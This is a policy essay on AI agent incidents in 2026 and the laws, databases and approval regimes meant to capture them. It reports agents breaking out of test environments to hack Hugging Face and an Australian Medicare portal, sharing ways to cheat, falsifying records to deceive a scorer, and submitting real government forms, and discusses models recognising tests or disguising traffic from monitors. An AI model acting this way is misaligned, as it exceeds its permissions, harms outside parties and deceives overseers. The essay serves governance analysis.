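Some lessons from the intrusion spread quickly. Hugging Face published a technical account of the attack in July, and OpenAI published its own in August. OpenAI worked with the maker of the software server to reproduce the flaws and check the repairs, which should protect other companies using the same product. OpenAI's announcement also led Anthropic to search its own tests. California's new AI law did not require OpenAI to report the intrusion, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

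OpenAI was slower to tell people about its other incidents. In late August, two outside researchers searching the internet for signs of unauthorized agent activity found more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers. They traced the edits to OpenAI's agents, which had used the site in May as another message board for sharing ways to cheat. The Next Web, citing Reuters, writes that OpenAI's officials had known about this for weeks without making it public. The researchers could find this evidence because it was on an open website, but they could not have found the message board on OpenAI's internal server.

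The best-documented delay concerns the Australian government. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It retrieved non-public files, but neither OpenAI nor the government has found evidence that it reached personal information. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government released to parliament.

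| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a weakness | 88 |
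| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister announces it | 97 |

This breach happened three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, so it is not evidence that OpenAI's later corrections failed. OpenAI found it by reviewing billions of past training and test runs, which suggests that the company had learned to look for such events. If OpenAI had noticed the breach in June, it would have had one more warning before its agents reached Hugging Face.

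The Medicare breach is a better test of whether OpenAI had learned to tell the people affected. On 26 August, OpenAI published its plan for handling future incidents, which included clearer responsibility for decisions about notifying others. It had already known about the Medicare breach for at least two weeks and waited another 15 days before telling Services Australia. Anthropic told the organizations affected by its first three incidents within three days of finding them. OpenAI may have needed some time to check what its agent had done, but 29 days is a long time to leave a government unaware of a security flaw in one of its systems.

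Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the situation unacceptable. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that he criticized both the delay and OpenAI's use of a general mailbox. Services Australia provides that address for members of the public to report security problems. It was a reasonable place to report a weakness, but a poor way to tell a government that a company's own agent had broken into its systems. The email described a "security vulnerability", and nobody read it for almost 36 hours.

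The government caused some of the delay itself. Its staff took nine days to pass the news from the mailbox to the prime minister's office and the national cyber security and AI safety bodies. Services Australia had also failed to notice the break-in during the 83 days before OpenAI's email. Albanese ordered an urgent review of how Australia responds to cyber incidents involving AI.

White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized to Australian parliamentarians in October and described new internal measures for dealing with rogue agents. One of the METR and Redwood investigators had already warned, in an essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, that the Hugging Face attack was a major warning shot and might be the last. Nobody can check that prediction yet. Hugging Face was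 able to shut the agents out, and the Medicare portal held no sensitive records, but a hospital or a power company might have fared worse. Under the same procedures, it could also have waited 83 days to hear about an intrusion.

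## Do current reporting rules and databases capture agent incidents?

OpenAI decided for itself when to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, and other developers have had the same freedom. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes how Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during a test conducted by an outside laboratory. Google told the public nearly two months later, and only after *The Wall Street Journal* had asked for comment. No US federal law clearly requires a company to report such an incident. The European Union and three American states have reporting laws, but few, if any, of the agent incidents of 2026 clearly fall under them.

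### Who has to report what

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 55 applies to companies that develop the most powerful general-purpose models, and Article 73 applies to providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. According to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

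The American laws are California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315. They apply to "frontier developers", companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. California's law is already in force, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027 (DLA Piper, 2026).

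| Law | Who must report | What | To whom | Deadline | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" | August 2025, with enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | National authorities, or the AI Office if the provider also made the underlying model | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm | August 2026, with the main high-risk rules postponed |
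| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe one has occurred | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | The emergency management agency and the attorney general | 72 hours, as in New York | January 2027 |

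In all three states, a developer has only 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Sidhu and colleagues point out that this definition is based mainly on harm that has already happened and leaves out near misses.

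The three states share a definition of a critical safety incident, which covers four kinds of event:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, or changes or copies them, and death or injury results.
- A "catastrophic risk" turns into actual harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

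A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

All three governors signed these definitions into law before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July 2026. The last was J.B. Pritzker of Illinois, who signed SB 315 on 6 July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

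The reports are confidential, so other companies will learn little from them directly. Each state will publish a yearly summary instead, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. New York and Illinois will combine the incidents and remove the companies' names. Members of the public can also report incidents in all three states, but officials have to review only developers' reports.

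### A wrong payment, a near miss and the Hugging Face intrusion

Even if the retailer did business in all of these places, it would not have to report a wrong payment under any of these laws. The state laws apply to companies that train frontier models, and the retailer only uses one. Its refund agent is unlikely to count as high-risk in the EU, and sending £50 to the wrong account is not serious harm to property. If the agent emailed one customer's address to another, data protection law might require a report of the leak, but that report might not mention an agent.

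The model's maker would not have to report the fault either. Each refund is limited to £50, so the agent would need to make roughly 15 million wrong payments to cause $1 billion of damage. Even then, the maker would not have to report it, because confusing two customers called Maria Silva is neither theft nor an escape from anyone's control.

Suppose an agent at a frontier developer escapes its test environment and reaches the internet, but an engineer stops it before it affects anybody. Under the AI Act, this is not a serious incident because there was no harm. In the American states, only the deception category could apply, and it would not cover an agent that simply used a connection somebody had left open. If the agent had disguised its traffic to fool a monitor, the developer would have to judge whether the test was designed to provoke this deception and whether the deception showed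 a materially greater catastrophic risk. The developer would make that judgement alone, and nobody outside the company would know about the event.

The Hugging Face intrusion affected an outside company, but it is still hard to fit into the states' definition. LawAI, a legal research institute, concludes that three of the four categories do not apply. It says the fourth, deception, might apply, but that this is far from clear. The agents falsified some of their records and aimed to deceive the test's scorer, but the outside investigators saw no sign that they had hidden anything important.

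California officials decided the law did not apply. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Snow could not have considered the investigators' findings about falsified records, which were published later that month, but his office did not change its position after they came out. A spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

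That reading of the text is reasonable, but it defeats part of the law's purpose. In SB 53's opening findings, the legislature wrote that prompt reports would help the government respond if dangerous new abilities emerged. Hundreds of agents cooperated to break into another company, which is evidence of such an ability, yet California learned of the break-in from OpenAI's public announcement. The state's attorney general has since announced an investigation. OpenAI, which opposed a stricter bill in 2024, has called for strengthening SB 53.

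#### The EU's response

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office about the attack, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Bastians and Herbosch argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that this incident was reportable but future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta say the definition of a serious incident arguably does not cover it, because the attack caused no death, injury, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious damage to property. The European Commission's guidance treats cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding.

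In October the AI Office sent requests for information to OpenAI and to Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organizations. It had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor use of their models.

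The Commission had not opened a formal investigation by early December, although some reports call this one. A spokesperson said it had only sent the requests and was assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that formal proceedings could begin in December or January and lead to a fine of up to 3 percent of a company's yearly sales. The companies could argue that the AI Act's exemption for research covers them, because both sets of break-ins happened during tests. The Commission could reply that they had failed to assess the risks of their internal research.

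OpenAI has not formally reported every incident to the AI Office. A Commission spokesperson quoted in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* said that the office knew about another incident, "RubyGems", and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not sent a formal report. Without a clear threshold for how serious an incident must be to require a report, it is hard to tell whether this broke the law.

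### The voluntary American practices

The US government has published a definition that fits agents much better, although no company has to use it. It appears in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, issued in October 2026 by the federal standards, signals intelligence and cyber defence agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA). The agencies write "super intelligence", the administration's current term for AI.

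A control incident, in their definition, is an event in which one or more agents take significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker told them to take, and that compromise limits set by the operator. These limits may be explicit or implicit, and are meant to define the agent's task or keep people in control. The event counts whether it happens in development, testing or use, even if it affects nobody outside the company. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

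The Hugging Face intrusion is a control incident under this definition. The escape that an engineer stops in time is also one, because the agent has already crossed a limit. If the agent had found the way out but not used it, that would probably be a near miss.

The definition also covers strange events that involve no hacking. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model asked to fill in a practice copy of an American visa application. When the practice form failed to load, the model found the real one on the State Department's website and submitted 20 incomplete applications there in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode.

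The refund agent is a harder case. The agencies mention unauthorised financial transactions as an example of a control incident, but one £50 refund to the wrong Maria Silva is hardly "significant", though 3,650 of them in a year might be. The agencies have left a severity scale for future work, so the retailer would have to decide. If a fraudster's hidden instructions caused the payment, the agencies would not treat it as a control incident, because an attacker directed it. The customer loses the same money either way, so a reporting system that used only this definition would miss many of the failures that matter to her.

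The ten practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. They include keeping evidence, checking that agents are properly contained before restarting them, and notifying the government and the people affected. The agencies wrote them mainly for organizations that train or test very capable agents, though they say some may apply to companies that use agents.

A federal reporting process may follow. The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to repair any harm. At its first formal meeting, Hoefer writes, it assigned Emil Michael, who oversees research and engineering at the Department of War, to plan a process that AI companies would use to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. The agencies published their practices the next day. But the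 task force's instruction is not a law, and Fischer and Presta still found no clear federal duty to report at the end of November.

### Databases that depend on the news

Public databases collect incidents whether or not anyone has to report them. The two best known are the AI Incident Database, run by an independent group, and the AI Incidents Monitor, run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. The AI Incident Database accepts reports of alleged harm and near harm, including from the public. The OECD's monitor scans reputable news media for both hazards and harm that has occurred.

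The AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor both record few incidents compared with the number of agent runs. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 new incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56 percent more than the year before. The OECD's monitor scans the press automatically and adds hundreds a month. The refund agent alone would make 3,650 wrong payments a year, almost 16 times the AI Incident Database's worldwide count for 2024.

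That comparison depends on how one counts incidents. Sidhu and colleagues list as open problems whether to count repeated failures of the same kind as one incident or many, and whether to count harm across many separate deployments of a model together. An engineer would want one entry for the refund agent's fault and a count of how often it had occurred, but news stories rarely include that count.

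An event reaches the news only if somebody notices it, connects it with AI and tells a journalist who finds it interesting. Wrong payments usually meet none of these conditions. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from an AI governance think tank, notes that the public learned about the recent incidents only through independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies, and the companies that the agents had broken into. A database built from news stories could not have included these incidents before they were disclosed.

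Reliance on the news also distorts trends. Pustozerova and colleagues plot the OECD's figures and find that a large share of incidents now involve language models or agents. Agents are probably causing more harm than before because people use them far more, but journalists have also become much more interested in them since July.

The databases are still useful without a complete count. They are public and do not depend on a developer's goodwill. A tester could read them for ideas about how an agent might fail, since a single well-described case can show that a failure is possible. Finding every case of one type is harder. The AI Incident Database has several classification systems, but Sidhu and colleagues report that none of them covers every entry.

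### Does recording a failure stop it from recurring?

Court filings that cite invented cases are a good test of incident reporting, because this failure is unusually easy to detect and record. A lawyer asks a chatbot for precedents, it makes some up, and the lawyer cites them in a filing that the opponent has every reason to check. In June 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over invented cases from ChatGPT. The story received wide coverage, and the obvious remedy was to look up every case before citing it.

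Lawyers kept submitting AI-invented material to courts. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, maintains a public database of court decisions about such material. It listed about 120 cases in May 2025 and about 500 by early November.

The number of cases could have risen even if each lawyer had become less likely to make the mistake, because more lawyers were using AI and judges and opponents had learned what to look for. No one can know how many more cases there would have been without the publicity, but the mistake was clearly still not rare after two years of fines and news stories.

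The likely reason is that a database leaves thousands of people to correct the mistake separately, and many of them are making it for the first time. NASA's aviation reporting system sends an alert about a confusing taxiway to the airport, which can repaint it. A court could similarly have its electronic filing system look up each citation and reject any that matches no known case. This would catch invented cases even if the lawyer had never heard of *Mata v. Avianca*, but it would miss real cases that a chatbot had misquoted.

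### GovAI's recommendations

GovAI wants reporting rules that lead to such corrections. Zaheed Kara, who wrote its brief, makes seven recommendations, and the events of 2026 show why each might matter:

| Recommendation | Why it might have mattered in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | OpenAI's agents took over a server two weeks before they attacked Hugging Face |
| Cover training, testing and internal use | OpenAI never meant to release the main model involved |
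| Require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses | OpenAI chose the period that outsiders could study |
| Make it easier to trace an agent to whoever runs it | Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI told it whose agents were responsible |
| Specify which data developers must keep | Anthropic found an incident from January because the transcript still existed |
| Try out safe harbours to encourage early, candid reports | A candid report may expose a company to fines and lawsuits |
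| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons | OpenAI resumed testing after repairing the server without changing the agents |

Mandatory near-miss reports might have made the largest difference. If OpenAI had had to report the events of 27 June within 72 hours, a regulator would have known about them by 30 June, 11 days before the break-in. But this assumes OpenAI would have recognised the events as a near miss. Its on-call staff let the run continue, so they might not have reported it however the rules defined a near miss. Independent investigation does not depend on that judgement, but it starts only after something has gone wrong.

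There could also be too many near misses for regulators to handle. A large developer runs millions of tests, and in many of them agents will try something outside their instructions. If every attempt counted as a near miss, a state office might receive thousands of reports a week and read few of them, much as software maintainers cannot keep up with the flaws that AI finds. Regulators would first need a severity scale, which the American agencies have not yet written.

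### What a report about an agent should contain

A report is useful only if it contains enough to explain the failure. Pustozerova and colleagues asked 23 experts from universities and companies what a report should record when somebody attacks an agent. They mainly argue that an agent's failure develops over many steps, so a single input and output will rarely explain it. Besides the logs that Ezell and colleagues recommend, they want a record of what the agent read from and wrote to its memory, because an attacker can plant a false fact there weeks before the agent acts on it.

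They also distinguish what an agent could do from what it did. The retailer's agent may have access to ten tools and use two, or may in theory need approval from a clerk who approves everything without looking. A report should give both the intended and the actual level of independence. It should state whose permissions the agent was using and whether a person or another agent gave it the task.

The AI Act requires companies to keep logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, but it does not list tool calls, memory changes or tasks passed between agents as things to record. Six months may also be too short if an attacker works slowly.

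The experts warn that detailed reports create risks. An agent might falsify the logs. An attacker might cause an incident at a rival company to force it to reveal trade secrets in its report. And if agents write or analyse the reports, somebody could trick those agents into leaking information.

Pustozerova and colleagues therefore suggest that standardized reports should avoid free text and use categories broad enough for many incidents to share. This would protect privacy but lose much of the detail needed to correct the problem. "Agent paid wrong recipient" could describe a faulty search tool, a misread record or a fraud, and the retailer would need a different correction for each. They also propose giving broad categories to the public and the full account to investigators, which seems better. These are expert opinions, and nobody has yet tried the scheme on real incidents.

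### Models below the threshold

A good report form doesn't help if the company has no duty to fill it in. The American laws apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but a smaller model can do serious damage with the right tools. Matias and Zhang argue that thresholds based on computing power cannot account for agents, and that regulators should consider how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it has. By that standard, an agent that moves money for a hospital might need closer attention than a much larger model that only answers questions.

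This argument is strongest for open-weight models. A reporting duty that applies only to model developers will miss most incidents involving these models, even when the model is above the threshold, so the companies that build and use the agents would have to report too.

California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in the future and that more legislation might then be needed. For now, California and Illinois only encourage frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving their less powerful models.

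A wider reporting duty would be expensive, since thousands of small companies use agents and many have nobody who could write a technical report. Matias and Zhang propose shared infrastructure to lower the cost of reporting. A small company could then send a short description and its logs to its supplier, which would be better able to recognise a fault. They also point out that New York's law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, a problem that would grow if the law covered more companies.

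### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a rule that limits how others can use a report against whoever made it. American pilots, for example, can avoid a fine or suspension for an accidental violation if they report it promptly.

The main argument for safe harbours is that they encourage candour. Hoefer notes that a good report sets out what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. A lawyer suing the company would want the same information. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack, and it now faces questions and perhaps a fine. The AI Office may have good grounds for both, but another developer could conclude that it is safer to say as little as possible.

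The penalties for not reporting an incident may be too small to persuade developers to report. In New York, a large developer, defined as one with yearly revenue above $500 million, can be fined up to $1 million for a first failure to report and up to $3 million for later ones. The first fine would be at most 0.2 percent of yearly revenue, while a lawsuit over the incident could cost far more.

The argument against safe harbours is that companies should answer for the harm they cause. People harmed by an agent may need the company's account to prove their case, and a company could file a report mainly to protect itself. State law already keeps the reports out of public view, and LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says the consequences of a report to California are unclear. If companies also gained immunity, the public might never learn of a serious failure and the company might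 face no penalty for it.

Employees can sometimes reveal what a company leaves out, but their protection is limited. SB 53 protects certain employees who report a breach of the law or a danger from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. Outside evaluators get no protection from retaliation. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. The researchers dispute the breaches, and OpenAI denies their suggestion that the dismissals were about safety concerns.

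Aviation shows that a duty to report can coexist with protection for the reporter. Pustozerova and colleagues cite an EU regulation that combines mandatory and voluntary reporting with fair treatment of reporters and requires the removal of identifying details. This model does not transfer easily to AI. There are only a handful of frontier developers, compared with thousands of pilots in Europe, so anyone could guess which company had lost control of 1,200 agents in a hacking test, even if the report left out its name. Pilots also share the danger with their passengers, whereas an AI company decides how much to spend on other people's safety, and immunity would weaken one of its reasons to spend more.

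These objections are weaker for near misses, which leave no victim to compensate. A state could promise not to fine a developer for a near miss if the developer reported it within 72 hours, kept the evidence, and had not caused it deliberately. The promise would cover the report but not the underlying facts, so a customer later harmed by the same fault could still sue and demand the company's logs.

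## Should the law require approval before an agent is released?

A duty to report near misses would warn regulators earlier, but it would not let them stop a release. Several members of the US Congress now want the government to have that power. The law can control a release in four main ways, which differ in who decides that a product is safe enough:

| Arrangement | Who decides that the refund agent may start work | What happens if it is unsafe |
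|---|---|---|
| Approval | A regulator, after examining the evidence | The regulator refuses permission |
| Outside audit | The retailer, after an independent firm has checked its evidence | The auditor reports the problem, and the retailer may or may not act on it |
| Self-certification | The retailer, which declares that the agent meets legal standards | The regulator can order a correction after release |
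| Liability | The retailer, which need not show anyone its evidence | The people it harms can sue |

Most industries live under a mixture. American patients can often sue over a drug that the regulator approved, for instance.

### Drugs and cars

A company must persuade the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it in the United States. The best-known success of this system was keeping thalidomide off the American market around 1960, when the sedative harmed about 10,000 babies in countries where it was sold. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking the manufacturer for better evidence, and the FDA did not approve the drug at the time.

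Approval still misses many safety problems. Nicholas Downing and colleagues reported in *JAMA* in 2017 that 32 percent of the 222 new drugs the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010 later had a significant safety problem. Half of those problems took more than about four years to emerge. Most led to a new warning, and only three drugs left the market, so the figure does not mean that a third of the approvals were mistakes. But some mistakes were serious. An FDA scientist and his colleagues estimated that the painkiller Vioxx, sold from 1999 to 2004, had caused at least 88,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

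The harm from requiring approval is harder to see, because nobody can identify the patients who would have lived if a drug had arrived sooner. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the number of new drugs fell by more than half after Congress tightened the rules in 1962. Critics replied that the decline had begun earlier and that Britain had one too, so the law probably caused only part of it.

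Car companies in the United States certify that their own cars meet standards set by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which tests a sample of cars already on sale and can order recalls. New models can go on sale without the regulator's approval, but the system depends on companies admitting to defects. In 2014, General Motors began recalling 2.6 million cars over an ignition switch that could cut the engine and disable the airbags. The company had known of trouble with the switch for about a decade, and its compensation fund accepted 124 claims for deaths. NHTSA had twice considered investigating and decided against it.

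Recalls also leave many cars unrepaired, because owners have to bring them in. Software can be corrected remotely, but the correction may not work. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars and updated their driver-assistance software over the internet. Four months later, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the update worked, after crashes involving cars that had received it.

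Regulators do approve cars for one thing, pollution, and Volkswagen showed how a product can defeat that approval. Its engineers wrote software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced the car's pollution only while they ran. About 11 million diesel cars worldwide had the software. Researchers exposed it by measuring emissions on ordinary roads, years after regulators had approved the cars. An AI model that recognises tests could mislead a regulator in the same way, even if no engineer intended it to.

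Agents, like drugs and cars, differ in how easily the problems they cause can be fixed. A mechanic can replace a faulty switch in a car, but withdrawing a drug doesn't undo a heart attack it has already caused. An agent that pays refunds of up to £50 is closer to the car, while one that could publish a hospital's records is closer to the drug.

### What AI law requires now

The EU's AI Act requires a "conformity assessment" before a high-risk system goes on sale. The provider must show that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, accuracy and human oversight. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, the provider carries out the assessment itself, without outside approval. Some biometric systems need an outside assessor, and AI inside a product such as a medical device goes through that product's existing checks. These requirements have been postponed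 and will apply to the listed uses from December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from August 2028.

Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends mainly on its intended purpose. A general-purpose office agent isn't high-risk merely because somebody could use it to screen job applicants, but an employer who adapts it for screening may take on the provider's duties. A substantial change to a high-risk system requires a new assessment, unless the provider planned the change and covered it in the first one. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separate duties to evaluate and reduce risks. They don't need permission to release a model, but the European Commission can later restrict it or order its withdrawal.

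In the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported that month. The agreement implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments made in September. The commitments are voluntary, so a company that ignored its auditor would not be breaking the law. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after the auditors' deadline, so the first auditors may start work before they have a common standard to audit against.

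Meanwhile, the government has been deciding when some models come out, as the Center for American Progress describes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. An executive order of 2 June 2026 stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing of AI models. On 12 June the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July the press reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

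The Center, a think tank opposed to the administration, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate but objects to the secrecy. The administration refused to publish its framework for these decisions, so a president could hold back one company's model and favour a competitor's without giving reasons. Senators raised a similar concern in August. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), published by Senator Gillibrand's office, they asked which public process and standards the administration used to decide that a model was too dangerous.

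Officials who approve a product also learn little about the developer's other activities. Three days after the reported clearance, OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face, some of them running on GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards. The officials may still have been right about the public version.

### The three American bills

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

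| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Representative Lori Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who examines the model | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| Is approval needed before release? | No, but the government can block a dangerous model | Yes | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block a release |
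| Binding federal safety standards | No | Licence conditions | Yes |
| Does it reach models used only inside the company? | Yes, through reports and emergency orders | The licence applies to release | Yes, with tests before internal use |

The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act would leave the decision to release with the developer, according to a *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Congresswoman Trahan. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed verification organization and give it access to unredacted records at any time. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order.

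Under that version, a verifier would judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. This test is much looser than the one sketched by Buhl and colleagues, which capped the yearly chance of a catastrophe at one in ten million. A model worth billions to its users could pass while exposing other people to considerable danger. Short made the same objection to Wildavsky's way of adding up benefits and harms.

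The MONITOR Act would reverse the default by barring a model's release until someone approved it. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect put the administration's current practice into law. If so, it might address part of the Center for American Progress's complaint, because companies could at least read the rules.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders, and would let the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three but object to its timetable. The Secretary would receive emergency powers almost immediately, while most other measures would take 18 months to start. At its mid-2026 pace, OpenAI would release about eight more model families in those 18 months.

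None of the three would require the retailer to get approval for its refund agent. They concern the frontier model that the agent runs on, so the retailer would remain responsible for faults that come from its own instructions, tools and records.

None of them would override stronger state laws either, a change since the summer. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding their own rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports. A September Senate draft combined a duty of care with a power to block unsafe models, but it would also have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The revised FRONTIER Act sets a federal minimum instead, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford note in *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026).

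All three will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January. Democrats, who sponsor most of this legislation, will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but well short of the two-thirds needed in each chamber to override a presidential veto.

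### Shavell's four factors

The economist Steven Shavell asked in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) when society should control a risk by rules set in advance and when by lawsuits afterwards. A company that expects to pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to take every precaution worth its cost, even without a regulator telling it which to take. Shavell identified four factors that determine how well this incentive works in practice.

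The first factor is who knows more about the risk. Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the company, which makes sense if the company understands the risk better than a regulator does. The retailer certainly knows more about refunds. A frontier developer usually knows more about its model, but a government may know more about weapons, classified threats and what has gone wrong at other developers. Shavell's comparison also shows only who knows more, and that party may still not know enough. In June 2026, OpenAI had far more information about its agents than any official did, and still misjudged them.

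The case for requiring approval also depends on whether the company could pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a precaution costs £2 million and lowers the chance of a £1 billion disaster by one percentage point. It prevents £10 million of expected harm, so society should want the company to take it. But a company with only £100 million in assets cannot lose more than that, so the precaution reduces its expected loss by only £1 million, which is less than the precaution costs.

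The retailer could easily pay for 350 wrong refunds. Anthropic, which Hashim and colleagues valued at $1.3 trillion when it went public in November, could pay for most disasters whose damage can be measured in money. A start-up could not, and no company could compensate for an epidemic that killed millions of people. Compulsory insurance would help cover the damage a start-up couldn't pay for, though there would also be a limit to what an insurer could pay.

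The third factor is whether the company can escape a lawsuit. If a wealthy company expects only one disaster in ten to lead to a successful claim, the same precaution again saves it £1 million instead of £10 million. A court could make up for this by multiplying the damages by ten, but then the company would need £10 billion to pay them. Companies can easily escape lawsuits over agents because many of the agents' failures go unnoticed. Even a customer who notices a missing £50 refund is unlikely to hire a lawyer.

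Finally, requiring approval has administrative costs. Courts deal only with cases where somebody has sued, whereas a regulator has to examine every release, including the harmless ones. If the retailer changed its agent every week, it would need 52 approvals a year, and so would thousands of other businesses. Reviewing the models of a few frontier developers would cost much less per person protected.

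The factors mostly favour liability for the refund agent. The exception is that customers will not sue over £50, but a rule requiring the retailer to repay them promptly would fix that more cheaply than approval. For a frontier model that could cause a catastrophe, the limits on what a company can pay and the difficulty of tracing harm both favour regulation in advance. I think the most useful result of applying Shavell to AI is that the answer on approval differs between the model and most of the products built on it.

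#### Why use both?

Shavell expected the best policy to combine regulation and liability. Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson gave another reason to combine them in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (1990). They studied negligence, under which a company pays only if a court finds that it took too little care. If the company cannot predict how much care a court will demand, it may take too much or too little. A regulator can correct for too little care by setting a minimum in advance.

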